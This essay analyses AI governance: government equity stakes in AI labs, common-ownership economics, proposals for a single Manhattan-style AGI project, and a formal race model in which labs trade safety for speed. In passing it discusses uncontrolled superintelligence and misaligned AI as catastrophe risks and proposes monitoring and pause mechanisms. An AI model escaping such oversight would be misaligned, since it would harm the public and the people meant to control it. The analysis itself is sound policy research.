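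Spencer Ackerman, a national-security journalist, wants the government to nationalise AI companies without waiting for a collapse. In October, *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026) called AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not control. Some readers thought he was proposing a bailout, so he clarified in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (Ackerman, 2026) that the owners should get nothing, and named the Defense Production Act as the means of taking the companies. Using that law to take a whole company without payment would conflict with the Fifth Amendment, which requires just compensation for property taken for public use.

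### The Intel precedent

None of these proposals had become law by early December, and no frontier lab had announced a transfer of shares to the US government. The government did, however, own stakes in 41 other businesses at the start of that month, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. In July, Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes*, counted 30 deals and valued the largest holding, 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel, at $42 billion.

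In August 2025, the administration exchanged Intel's grants under the CHIPS Act, which Congress had set aside for chip factories, for Intel stock at $20.47 a share. *Wind of change* notes that this required no new legislation or money. The stake is passive and carries no board seat, roughly the arrangement that advocates of a small public share in the labs have in mind.

A government can influence a company through its other powers even when it is a passive shareholder. *USA Inc. could become Nvidia's next big shareholder* (Primack, 2026) reports on board materials, unsealed in a shareholder lawsuit, that describe a Commerce Department lawyer warning Intel's finance chief against the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". The finance chief was also told that refusal would have consequences, and that the board should consider what the administration could do for Intel, "including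 with customers". None of this pressure depended on shareholder votes. The offer of customers matters most for competition, because a state that steers buyers to a company it partly owns steers them away from that company's rivals.

The Daily Wire reports that Intel shareholders are also arguing in a Delaware court that the CHIPS Act did not authorise the government to take equity. If they win, the government would find it harder to turn grants into shares, though a donation like OpenAI's would raise different legal questions.

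The US government may take a stake in Nvidia next. White House officials have urged serious consideration of the idea, but EconoTimes' *Trump Weighs U.S. Government Stake in Nvidia After Intel Deal* (2026) found no size, price or timetable. Owning part of Nvidia would give the government nearly the opposite interest from owning part of the labs. Nvidia earns more when labs outbid one another for chips, so its shareholders gain from fiercer competition between labs.

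### How one owner of several rivals softens competition

Economists call it common ownership when the same investor holds shares in competing companies. Managers who serve their shareholders normally try to maximise their own company's profit. But if those shareholders also hold shares in a rival, they lose part of what they gain when the company wins a customer from that rival.

A small model shows the size of the effect. Two labs sell quantities q₁ and q₂ of the same service. The price is 12 minus total output, and production costs nothing. Each lab maximises its own profit plus a weight *w* on its rival's, so lab 1 chooses q₁ to maximise

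q₁(12 − q₁ − q₂) + *w* × q₂(12 − q₁ − q₂).

When lab 1 sells an extra unit, it earns the market price for that unit but lowers the price of everything both labs sell. If *w* is zero, lab 1 ignores lab 2's lost revenue. Lab 1's best output satisfies 12 − 2q₁ − (1 + *w*)q₂ = 0, and because the labs are identical, each produces 12/(3 + *w*).

| Weight *w* on the rival's profit | Output of each lab | Price | Profit of each lab |
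|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| 0.5 | 3.4 | 5.1 | 17.6 |
| 1 | 3 | 6 | 18 |

When *w* is 1, the two labs behave as a joint monopoly and customers pay 50% more than under full competition. Both labs still exist, so counting rivals would not reveal the loss of competition.

The same reasoning applies to research. Suppose a larger training run costs $10 billion and brings in $12 billion, of which $8 billion comes from customers who leave the other lab. An independent lab gains $2 billion and goes ahead. A lab with *w* at 0.5 subtracts half of its rival's $8 billion loss from that gain, gets minus $2 billion and cancels the run. Common ownership can therefore slow research. It can also narrow the capability gap between labs, because a lab that counts its rival's gains as partly its own has less reason to keep a discovery secret.

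In the usual theory, managers weight each shareholder's interests by that shareholder's votes, so *w* depends on who holds the votes. If the government holds 5% of each of two labs, each lab's own founders hold 25% of it, and the remaining shareholders are too small to count, then *w* is 0.05² / (0.05² + 0.25²), or about 0.04, and the price rises from 4 to 4.1. Under a Sanders-style tax, the government would hold 50% and the founders 12.5%, which makes *w* about 0.94 and the price 5.9, almost the monopoly level. If the government's shares carry no votes, *w* is zero.

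These figures are only as reliable as the assumption about control. Without the founders, the same formula gives the 5% shareholder a *w* of 1, as if it ran both companies, which few people would believe.

### What happened to air fares

The best-known evidence on the effects of common ownership comes from American airlines, many of which have the same large investment companies as shareholders. *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership* (Azar, Schmalz and Tecu, 2014) measured common ownership on each route by combining each airline's share of the traffic with its investors' holdings. When the measure rose on a route, fares tended to rise too. The pattern held when the analysis used only the ownership changes caused by two large investors combining.

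Dennis, Schenone and Gerardi (2022), in *Revisiting the Effect of Common Ownership on Pricing in the Airline Industry*, replied that a measure built from both traffic and ownership cannot show which of the two goes with higher fares. When they recalculated the measure, its link with fares remained with real traffic shares and fake ownership, but disappeared with real ownership and fake traffic shares. They also objected to the treatment of bankrupt airlines. At least one major carrier was under bankruptcy protection in half of the quarters studied, and the link becomes much weaker if shareholders of bankrupt carriers are assumed to lose either their control or their claim on profits.

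In *A Refutation of "Common Ownership Does Not Have Anti-Competitive Effects"* (2022), the original team of Azar, Schmalz and Tecu showed a flaw in the test that used artificial traffic shares. When an airline left a route, their critics set its share to zero without raising anyone else's. If two airlines had half the traffic each and one left, the shares added up to only 50%, and the measure fell even though ownership had not changed. With a corrected test, changes in ownership predicted fares more strongly than in the original study.

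That answer seems convincing about the test, but it does not settle how much control investors have over a company, bankrupt or not. The estimated effect is also modest. On a route with two equal airlines, the corrected estimates imply that moving *w* from 0 to 1 would raise fares by about 3 to 4%, compared with 50% in the model above. The difference is partly because airlines have large costs, while in the model the whole price is profit.

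*Revisiting the Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership* finds that common ownership by BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, the three giant fund managers, was associated with lower airline fares, while common ownership by other shareholders was associated with higher ones. Its explanation is that investors who hold shares across every industry also own part of the airlines' customers and suppliers, so they lose money when fares are high.

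### Does the theory fit a state and its AI labs?

Frontier labs already have investors in common. WIRED's *OpenAI and Anthropic May Be Rivals, but Investors Aren't Picking Sides* counted about 90 firms that had invested in both companies, including roughly a third of Anthropic's investors. MGX, an Abu Dhabi government fund, holds shares in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The labs still compete for customers, staff and first place. Minority stakes without control evidently leave plenty of rivalry, and there is little reason to expect a non-voting 5% government stake to reduce it more through ownership alone.

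A government differs from other shareholders, though, because it doesn't need votes to get its way. Intel's board felt the pressure before the government owned any shares, and Anthropic lost its newest models for 18 days to a government that owned none of it. A stake could change the government's motive for using such powers, but here too 5% adds less than it seems to. The federal tax on corporate profits is 21%, so Washington already has a claim on a lab's profits four times as large as the proposed stake. It also taxes the companies that buy AI services, so it gains when those services are cheap, much like a fund manager who owns a slice of every company.

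The state may care more about staying ahead of China than about profit. The model can represent this by assuming that the state values each unit of American output at *v* on top of the profit, and that it can make the labs act accordingly. Each lab then produces (12 + *v*)/(3 + *w*). When *w* is 1 and *v* is 4, each lab produces 4 units, the same as if the two labs were independent. If the state values output this highly, it cancels the softening of competition, and if it values output more, the labs produce more than they would under ordinary competition.

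Foreign competition works in the same direction. If a third, Chinese lab that the US government does not own joins the market and all three labs are independent, each sells 3 units at a price of 3. If the two American labs act as one, they sell 4 units between them and the Chinese lab sells 4, so its market share grows from a third to a half. The Americans' combined profit falls from 18 to 16. A US government that owned the American labs would therefore have both strategic and financial reasons to keep them competing, as long as the Chinese product is a close substitute. Today's best open-weight models are close substitutes for everyday work but less so for the hardest tasks, where a common owner would have more room to raise prices.

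The risk of a quiet cartel seems small with a passive 5% stake and large with a voting 50% stake, unless the commission took its competition mandate seriously. Trump's record as a shareholder suggests that he cares about returns as well as strategy. Primack notes that he regularly boasts about the rise in Intel's stock.

### Central control and the conflict of interest

Adam Thierer objects to public stakes of any size. In R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he argues that "hard" nationalisation and "soft" equity partnerships both treat AI as too important to leave to competitive markets. In a market, companies find out what works by trying different things, whereas officials who co-owned the labs would have to decide which companies and technical approaches to support. This argument is strong against a single public owner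 with full control, but weaker against an equal, passive stake in every leading lab, which would leave technical choices with the labs.

Even equal stakes could favour the labs that already lead. The American Action Forum warns that a government shareholder would tend to protect incumbents, and says the US government has never before taken direct stakes in an industry's most dominant firms. Start-ups would be regulated by a government that gains financially when their larger competitors succeed.

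Kalash (2026) describes the same conflict from the companies' side in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* A lab might consider giving the government a stake of 1 to 5% cheap "political insurance" against antitrust cases and strict regulation. Some historical evidence supports this worry. *The Shareholder's Brake* examines American banks in the Depression, General Motors after 2008 and Norwegian oil, and concludes that when a state both owned and regulated an industry, it nearly always put its interest as an owner first.

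Kalash would still accept public stakes under strict conditions. A fund separate from any ministry that regulates or buys AI would hold the shares, with its votes capped or suspended. The labs would get no immunity from antitrust or liability law and no preference in government purchasing. Suspending the votes would set *w* to zero in the usual theory, but it would not reduce the kind of pressure Intel faced. Kalash also recommends open tenders with an audit trail, which address that pressure more directly by making it harder for officials to send customers to a favoured company.

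Thierer would instead rely on broad taxes and general rules. A tax would share the gains without giving officials a stake in particular companies, but a tax on profits raises nothing from an unprofitable lab whose shares may be worth billions.

Kalash also wants the state to promise not to rescue labs automatically. That promise would be hard to keep if the public held shares in a lab that was about to fail, since its failure would wipe out the public's investment and leave one fewer competitor at the frontier.

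## One national project in place of several labs

A government could own part of every lab and still let the labs compete. Some proposals would instead combine the leading American or Western labs in one project under state direction. They usually follow the example of the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. Supporters hope that a single project would outpace China, keep spies away from the most powerful models and give elected officials control of them.

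### The proposals of 2024 and 2025

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the best-known version of the idea in June 2024 in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would be running a project to build superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. He expected the labs to merge "voluntarily" (his quotation marks), perhaps through a joint venture with the big cloud companies and the government, rather than be seized outright. They would deal with the Pentagon much as Boeing or Lockheed Martin does. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and the project would use every AI chip it could find.

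Aschenbrenner argued that no start-up can stop a determined foreign intelligence service from stealing its models, and that no chief executive should have sole command of a decisive weapon. He also thought competing labs would struggle to agree to give up part of their lead for the sake of safety. He conceded that the government might start late and clumsily, as it did with the atomic bomb. Officials set up a uranium committee after Einstein wrote to the president in 1939, but gave the physicist Enrico Fermi only $6,000 for research. The full-scale effort began in December 1941.

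Five months after Aschenbrenner's essay, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on China, took up the same comparison. Its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) puts a "Manhattan Project-like program" at the top of its 32 recommendations. The program would race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the commission defines as AI that equals or surpasses people in every kind of thinking. The commission named two specific measures. Congress would let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the defence secretary would give AI supplies a "DX" rating, the highest priority for defence orders. Neither measure requires labs to merge, so a government could sign such contracts with five labs and let them compete for the next round.

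*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, includes something like a merger. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose American rivals are three to nine months behind. In one of its two endings, the president uses the Defense Production Act to shut down the AGI projects of the five trailing companies and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain, which raises OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%. A committee of company leaders and government officials ends up in control of the superintelligence, and a summary of the ending describes the result as largely good for the world.

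Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, asked how to make such a project less dependent on luck, without taking a position on whether anyone should build it. After interviewing experts she proposed seven features:

- reporting rules and protected channels that bring warning signs to the leadership quickly
- risk thresholds at which work must pause
- a board of technical experts with legal power to block the training of a new model
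- internal auditors, and a risk-monitoring team separate from the people managing the risks
- a division that follows rivals' progress and prepares for diplomatic crises
- research on how to verify international agreements
- limits on how far AI may automate the project's own research

She also explains how a president might create a single project without buying any company. The Defense Production Act covers the distribution of essential supplies as well as defence orders, so a president might use it to direct all the chips to the project. Nobody else could then train a frontier model. Lawyers disagree about whether the act allows this, especially without the approval of Congress or the courts.

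### What has happened since

No two frontier labs had merged by early December 2026. Aschenbrenner expected the project to start between late 2026 and 2028, and that period has only just begun, so events have not refuted him. He was right that security officials would take a close interest in the labs. But the Pentagon spent much of 2026 trying to exclude Anthropic from defence work, which is the opposite of pooling the country's best labs. Aschenbrenner has become an AI investor, with a hedge fund that Fortune (2025) put at $1.5 billion.

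When *AI 2027* came out, Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* explained that the scenario's forecasters did not expect the government to nationalise the labs fully. The same team, the AI Futures Project, has since written a scenario with a closer race. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* notes that several companies were competing for the lead at the start of 2026, and it puts two rivals only one month behind OpenBrain. A closer race makes a merger harder to arrange. When one company is clearly ahead, the government can close the others and give their chips to the leader. But when Anthropic and OpenAI are within a point of each other on Epoch AI's index, neither is the obvious core of a national project, and whichever company the government passes over has a strong case to take to court.

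Private money has also weakened one of the original arguments for a national project, that only a state could pay for it, as was true of the atomic bomb. In July 2025, *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) described a national project that spent the same share of the American economy as the Apollo programme did at its peak, about $244 billion a year. Less than a year later, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reported that the world's yearly spending on AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion.

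Computing power is also moving between rivals through the market, without any merger. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. Epoch AI calculates that if Anthropic and OpenAI keep adding chips a third faster than the world as a whole, their combined share of the total would rise from about 20% to about 80% within five years. That would also be consolidation, but into two companies rather than one.

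### What pooled computing power buys

The easiest benefit of a merger to estimate is a larger training run. If three labs of equal size merge and put all their chips into one run, effective compute triples at once. Each lab would have reached that level alone before long, so the gain is the time saved.

Algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, on the estimate by Ho and colleagues. A fourfold yearly increase in hardware is a reasonable assumption, because OpenAI's computing power grew at about that rate in 2024 and 2025. Together these multiply effective compute by 24 each year. If a merger multiplies the largest lab's computing power by *k*, and effective compute grows by a factor of *g* a year, the lab alone would need *t* years to make the same gain, where *g*^*t* = *k*. Therefore

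*t* = ln *k* / ln *g*.

Merging three equal labs would save ln 3 / ln 24, or 0.35 years (about four months). If the supply of chips stopped growing and only algorithms improved, *g* would be 6 instead of 24, and the merger would save about seven months. A merger saves more time when the field is moving slowly, because each lab would take longer to reach the same level alone.

Real labs have unequal computing power. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips, Anthropic 1 million or more, and xAI 600,000 to 700,000. Merging those three would only have doubled OpenAI's total. Google's and Meta's labs are harder to estimate because they share chips with their parent companies' other businesses. If each used about half of its parent's chips, all five labs together had the equivalent of some 6.5 million H100s, about 3.5 times as many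 as the largest lab. The table applies the formula to these and other cases.

| Who pools their chips | Multiple of the largest lab's computing power | Time saved at 24-fold growth | Time saved at sixfold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | 2 | 2.6 months | 4.6 months |
| OpenBrain and its trailing rivals in *AI 2027* | 2.5 | 3.5 months | 6.1 months |
| Three equal labs | 3 | 4.1 months | 7.4 months |
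| The five American labs with the most chips | 3.5 | 4.7 months | 8.4 months |
| Berg and Ho's national project, from merging alone | 4 to 5 | 5 to 6 months | 9 to 11 months |

Berg and Ho themselves say that merging alone would bring computing power forward by about a year. That sounds like a much larger effect because they count only hardware, which would take 12 to 14 months to grow four- or fivefold at a rate of fourfold a year. But the labs would also be improving their algorithms, so they would reach the same capability in about half that time.

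The growth rate is the weakest part of the estimate. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) gives an older figure of threefold a year for algorithms, which would make the gain from merging three equal labs just over five months. Recent evidence suggests faster growth. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that the loss of OpenAI's models has fallen about seven times faster since February 2026 than it did from 2022 until then. If effective compute were now growing a hundredfold a year, the merger would save less than three months. In *gw's Shortform*, a commenter writing as gw suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research at once. In that case the fast pace is partly temporary, and four months remains a fair estimate.

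The Epoch Capabilities Index has recently risen by 14 points a year, or about five points every four months. Kimi K3, the best Chinese model in the August ranking, was about five points behind Claude Fable 5. A merger that went perfectly could have roughly doubled that gap if China had not merged its own labs in response.

### What the calculation leaves out

A merger raises effective compute once and does not by itself make it grow faster afterwards. If the merged project then improved more slowly than separate labs would have, it would eventually fall behind where they would have been. For example, if its algorithms improved fourfold a year instead of sixfold, it would lose the benefit of tripled computing power in 2.7 years. If they improved threefold, it would lose the benefit in about 1.6 years.

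Delay is a more immediate danger. The merged staff would have to choose one set of software, move data between incompatible systems, obtain security clearances and decide whose research plan to follow. Four months without progress, or eight months at half speed, would cancel the gain from merging three equal labs. The nearest example is Google, which merged its two AI labs, Google Brain and DeepMind, in April 2023 and released its first Gemini model eight months later. Anthropic, a much smaller independent company, was the first rival to take GPT-4's place at the top, in March 2024. Google might have done worse with two separate labs, but even a single company with an enormous supply of chips did not gain a quick lead from a merger. Three rivals and a government department would probably take longer.

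Bureaucracy also affects which ideas researchers get to try. Some people cite nuclear fusion, where many groups worked in parallel in the 1960s before funding concentrated on one reactor design, the tokamak, and progress slowed. Others reply that progress slowed because fusion needed better magnets and materials, and that governments concentrated the funding because the problem was hard. Fusion is therefore only weak evidence about the effects of merging AI labs.

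The labs' recent history gives better evidence that variety matters. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* points out that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, around the arrival of reasoning models, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. One possible explanation is that both labs sped up when they learned to train reasoning models on a large scale, which Anthropic did later. A merged lab could have given every team the method in 2024, where separate labs are slower to share a discovery. But if the merged lab's managers had preferred another approach, they could have stopped every team from pursuing this one, and it might have taken longer for anyone to develop it.

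Researchers might also leave. Many would dislike the strict vetting, constant monitoring and reduced freedom to quit in Aschenbrenner's plan. Anthropic's founders have already left OpenAI, and a merger would put them back under the same management. A core team of only a few hundred would also exclude many people who know how to build frontier models. They could start new companies or take what they know abroad, unless the government stopped them.

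Some of the factors left out so far favour merging. Labs would pool their data and methods as well as their chips, and the data may be more valuable than the methods. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with combinations of public data and public methods from 2019 to 2025. Over those years, better data improved efficiency 12-fold, while better model designs improved it 3.7-fold. Their runs were millions of times smaller than a frontier run, so the proportions may differ at full scale. If two partners each brought the leading lab a secret that raised efficiency by 30%, and the gains combined fully, the lab would save two more months.

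More chips could also speed up research by allowing larger experiments. How much this helps depends on whether researchers run short of computing power or of ideas and labour. Tom Davidson, an AI researcher, judges in *Updates from METR report* (2026) that AI labour has already roughly doubled the speed of AI research. In his view, a shortage of computing power has not prevented this, but one could still appear later. If it does, a merged project would gain more than the formula implies, because its algorithms would also improve faster.

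Together, the omitted factors probably reduce the benefit to less than four months for at least the first year, when the merger would be most disruptive. The case for merging therefore has to rest mainly on safety, security or political control.

### Hadshar and Davidson's case against merging

Rose Hadshar and Davidson examine those other reasons in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), which they call a rough research note. They compare having several Western projects with having just one, which the government could create by merging labs or by closing all but the leader.

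They expect less racing at home, though perhaps not much less, because the project would have no Western competitor. Teams inside the project could still race one another, and regulation could restrain separate labs without merging them. Competition is also useful because rival labs look for faults in each other's systems, publish safety research to appear responsible and try to make products that customers trust. The Amazon report on Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 shows how such scrutiny works and how disruptive it can be. A single project would have no domestic rival with both the expertise and the motive to expose its mistakes.

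They are undecided on whether a single project would be faster. Pooled chips would speed it up, but bureaucracy and weaker innovation would slow it down, and China might speed up its own work or try harder to slow the United States down. A longer lead could allow the project to pause at a dangerous moment, though this depends on how labs trade safety for speed. But pausing might be politically harder if politicians had justified the project as a race against China.

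Whether a single project would be more secure is less clear. It would have fewer systems to defend and more help from government, but its value would attract earlier and more determined attacks. If it grew large enough, it might also employ more people and occupy more buildings than the separate labs combined, giving spies more ways in. The paper concludes that a single project would be harder to steal from but a more tempting target, and suggests that the government could instead impose strict security on several labs or provide it for them.

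Hadshar and Davidson worry most about concentration of power. A single project would have no competitor to make it sell its best models widely or cheaply. With only one project to supervise, the president and senior officials could also become more closely involved in it, so that the state and the project would no longer check each other. Congress could write limits into law, but the project would follow them as a matter of policy, whereas a company with competitors has to serve its customers to survive. They say they have seen no convincing explanation of what would stop a project with enormous power from ignoring its limits. They tentatively conclude that merging the labs would probably do more harm than good.

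They also reject the view that a merger is bound to happen. If AGI earns more than twice what it costs to develop, two projects can split the revenue evenly and still cover their costs. Competition law discourages monopolies, and governments can get involved through contracts without merging the labs. Recent events support this view. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and the government restricted both Anthropic and OpenAI that summer but left them separate.

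One of several replies to the note compares each independent project to a draw from an urn that contains safe and dangerous AIs. If three projects each have an independent 10% chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 27%. This figure exaggerates the benefit of merging, because labs use similar methods and would tend to fail in similar ways, and because a large project may not carry the same risk as a small one. Still, a single uncontrolled system could cause a disaster, and Hadshar and Davidson give little weight to the number of attempts.

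Other critics doubted that several labs could all be secure, since a spy needs to break into only the least secure one. Another objected to comparing one project with several at the same date, because a merged project might reach a given capability sooner and so have less time to prepare its security and safety work. On the estimate above, three equal labs would lose about four months of preparation by merging.

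The most serious disagreement is about which disaster is more likely. The authors put the chance of catastrophe from AI systems with the wrong goals below 10%, lower than many in the field do, so they give more weight to the danger of people seizing power. Someone who considers loss of control much more likely has less reason to worry about which humans are in charge, but need not support a merger. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, expect uncontrolled superintelligence to be catastrophic by default. They rate the risk of losing control as high both with an American national project and with lightly regulated private labs. In their judgement, the national project lowers the risk of misuse from high to low, but raises the risks of war and of lasting authoritarian rule from medium to high. They prefer an international halt to either option.

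Hadshar and Davidson's conclusion holds up fairly well against these replies, except on security. If officials came to believe that several labs could not be protected, the argument for one secure site would become much stronger. But their warning about power depends on the labs really competing. If one lab pulled far ahead on its own, for instance by automating its research, the public would face many of the dangers of a single project without any of the checks that a law could place on one. In November 2026, Davidson thought full automation of AI research was closer than he had previously believed, which makes such a lead harder to dismiss.

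### Does rivalry end or move inside?

The leaders of the Manhattan Project paid for competing methods within a single national project. At Oak Ridge in Tennessee, engineers built plants for three ways of enriching uranium, while reactors at Hanford in Washington State made plutonium. In 1944 scientists at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs, discovered that their planned gun-type design would not work with reactor-made plutonium. They could switch to implosion, which compresses the plutonium with explosives, because a small group had already been studying it.

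The government later brought back rivalry between whole laboratories while keeping its domestic monopoly on nuclear weapons. In 1952 it opened a second weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, after the physicists Edward Teller and Ernest Lawrence complained that Los Alamos was developing the hydrogen bomb too slowly. Los Alamos tested a hydrogen device two months later, and Livermore's first tests failed. But Livermore became a serious competitor over time and designed the compact warhead for the Navy's first Polaris missiles. The two laboratories competed for assignments and money from the same government, and scientists at each could criticise the other's designs with expert knowledge.

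An AI project could copy this arrangement, and Hastings-Woodhouse recommends giving each approach to safety research its own team because nobody knows which will work. In capability research, however, trying several approaches conflicts with pooling chips. If the project splits its chips equally among three teams, each has only what one of three equal labs had before, and the four-month gain disappears. Putting all the chips into one run keeps the gain but loses most of the variety. The project could have small teams test rival ideas and then fund a single large run, but some methods show their value only at large scale, so it might reject a good one.

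Teams inside a project would also compete for different rewards. A private lab can win customers with a method its rivals dismiss, but a team in a national project has to persuade the officials who allocate the chips, and might do so by promising faster results than other teams. Safety could therefore still suffer from haste, even within one official project. A board that judged teams on safety as well as speed could reduce this pressure, but it would depend heavily on information from people who wanted its approval.

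Outsiders would find it much harder to see who was ahead. They now compare labs by testing released models, but teams at a secure site would release little or nothing. If the project withdrew the American labs' newest products and sold none of its own, American businesses could have worse AI than before, and the best model available to an ordinary company might be Chinese and open-weight. This could happen even while the American lead over China was growing in secret.

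### One pretrainer, many sellers

A hybrid could keep some competition while ending the race to build the largest model. In Forethought's version, a central project would do only safety testing and pretraining, which is the first and usually largest stage of training. It would share models nearly as good as its best with many private companies, which would train them further, build products and sell access. A fuller version would ban the project from selling to the public, and would ban everyone else in the West from increasing the effective compute used in pretraining. Under those bans, the project could not charge consumers monopoly prices, and no Western rival could pressure it to cut corners.

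The companies would all start from the same model, so any capability gap between them would come only from what they added to it. A newcomer could compete without first paying for an enormous training run. But the companies would depend on one supplier, which could favour some of them or charge too much unless the law required equal terms. Chinese open-weight models would limit the supplier's power a little, because companies could build on a model like Kimi if the central project became slow or expensive, though this would put them several months behind.

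The harder problem is deciding where pretraining ends. Kaplan notes that models learn to solve science problems and write code during reinforcement learning, the stage in which they learn from the results of their own attempts. Reasoning models owe much of their ability to it. If private companies could use unlimited computing power at this stage, they might resume the race there. If the central project did most of this stage as well, the companies would have little left to compete over except price and convenience. OpenAI's recent progress in pretraining makes the hybrid more relevant than it would have been in 2025, but the government would still have to limit the later stages.

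Forethought also suggests a simpler rule that leaves the labs separate. The leading lab would have to sell its rivals any model trained with a tenth or less of the effective compute of its best one. At 24-fold annual growth, effective compute increases tenfold in just under nine months, so a rival could always buy a model about nine months behind the leader's. OpenAI and Anthropic are already much closer than that, and even xAI and Meta were only about eight months behind in the August ranking. The rule would change little today, but it would limit the gap if one lab's lead began to grow.

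## A formal race model: fewer rivals and shared information

Whether a merger would make the leading lab more careful depends on how close its nearest remaining rival is and how badly that rival wants to win. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, presents a simple mathematical model of this. In the model, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI, and each can go faster by taking fewer precautions.

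### The rules of the race

Each team has a capability *c* between 0 and some maximum μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the AI first. Its project succeeds with probability *s*, and otherwise causes a disaster that is equally bad for everyone.

Capability and safety are measured in the same unit because the model subtracts one from the other. A capability lead of 0.2 is worth as much as the speed a team would gain by dropping a fifth of all possible precautions. Nobody knows how to convert points on the Epoch Capabilities Index into this unit, so the model can show whether an intervention raises or lowers the risk of disaster, but it can't estimate that risk for real labs.

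Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to every team. If another team wins safely, a team receives 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity, the loss it suffers because someone else won. Enmity ranges from 0, where a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. Common ownership would lower *e*, since the weight *w* that a lab puts on its rival's profit corresponds to 1 − *e* if profit is all the labs care about. The 5% voting stake in the earlier example would reduce enmity only from 1 to 0.96.

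### How much safety a lead allows

Suppose all capabilities are public and the leader is ahead of the next team by *D*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can give way and receive (1 − *e*) × *s*. To win instead, it must cut its own safety below *s* − *D*, so winning is worth slightly less than *s* − *D* to it. The follower therefore gives way as long as

*s* − *D* ≤ (1 − *e*) × *s*, which is the same as *s* ≤ *D*/*e*.

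The leader wants to be as safe as it can be without losing, so it sets its safety level to *D*/*e*, capped at 1. With *D* = 0.2 and *e* = 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4. The follower could win only with safety below 0.2, and it already gets 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 by letting the leader win.

Armstrong and colleagues state the same formula. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) derives it as a special case of a more general model and adds the follower's safety level, which is 1 − *e* times the leader's. The follower loses the race, but its lower safety level prevents the leader from becoming any safer.

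The *e* in the formula is the follower's enmity, so a leader with no ill will towards anyone still has to cut corners on safety if the team behind it would hate to lose.

In the model, when two teams are tied, *D* is zero, so safety is zero and disaster is certain. That is too bleak for today's labs. OpenAI and Anthropic are nearly tied, yet Anthropic kept Mythos off the general market, so something the model leaves out must be restraining the labs.

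### The number of rivals and their enmity

Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random, with every value from 0 to μ equally likely. The average gap between the best two of *n* teams is then μ/(*n* + 1). Adding teams brings the best two closer together on average, which reduces *D* and therefore safety. The table shows the chance of disaster, calculated from their formulas with μ = 2, under three assumptions about what the teams know.

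| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 1 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0% | 25% | 32% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

In an example with public capabilities and full enmity, going from three teams to two lowers the risk from 53% to 42%. Keeping all three teams but halving their enmity, which makes defeat less painful, lowers it more, to 32%.

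Extra teams can also make the race safer when each team knows only its own capability, because only weak teams then take large risks, and a weak team rarely beats many others. If μ is 5 and enmity is 0.5, the risk is 3% with two teams and just over 1% with five.

These are averages over random draws, but a government would merge particular labs. If the leader absorbs the team in second place, *D* grows to the leader's distance from the team in third place. If the leader absorbs a lower-ranked team, *D* stays the same unless the merger also makes the leader more capable.

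### Absorbing one rival while another remains

In the original model, every team has the same enmity towards every other team. This example extends the model by letting enmity differ and treating each rival separately, so the leader must choose a safety level at which every rival would give way.

Suppose a domestic rival is 0.2 behind the leader with an enmity of 0.5. It allows the leader a safety level of 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. A foreign rival is further back, at 0.3, but its enmity is 1, so it allows only 0.3. The leader has to stay within both limits, so it chooses 0.3. If the leader absorbs the domestic rival, as in the merger proposals, its safety level stays at 0.3 because the foreign rival already set the limit.

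The merger would increase safety if it also made the leader more capable. If pooled chips added 0.1 to the leader's capability, the foreign rival would be 0.4 behind and safety would rise to 0.4. If the disruption of merging instead reduced the leader's capability by 0.1, safety would fall to 0.2. Removing the domestic rival increases safety by itself only when the foreign rival is further behind than the domestic one. With the foreign rival 0.6 behind, for example, absorbing the domestic rival would raise the leader's safety from 0.4 to 0.6.

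The case for merging American labs to reduce corner-cutting is therefore weakest when China is close and hostile, which is when supporters of a merger find it most attractive.

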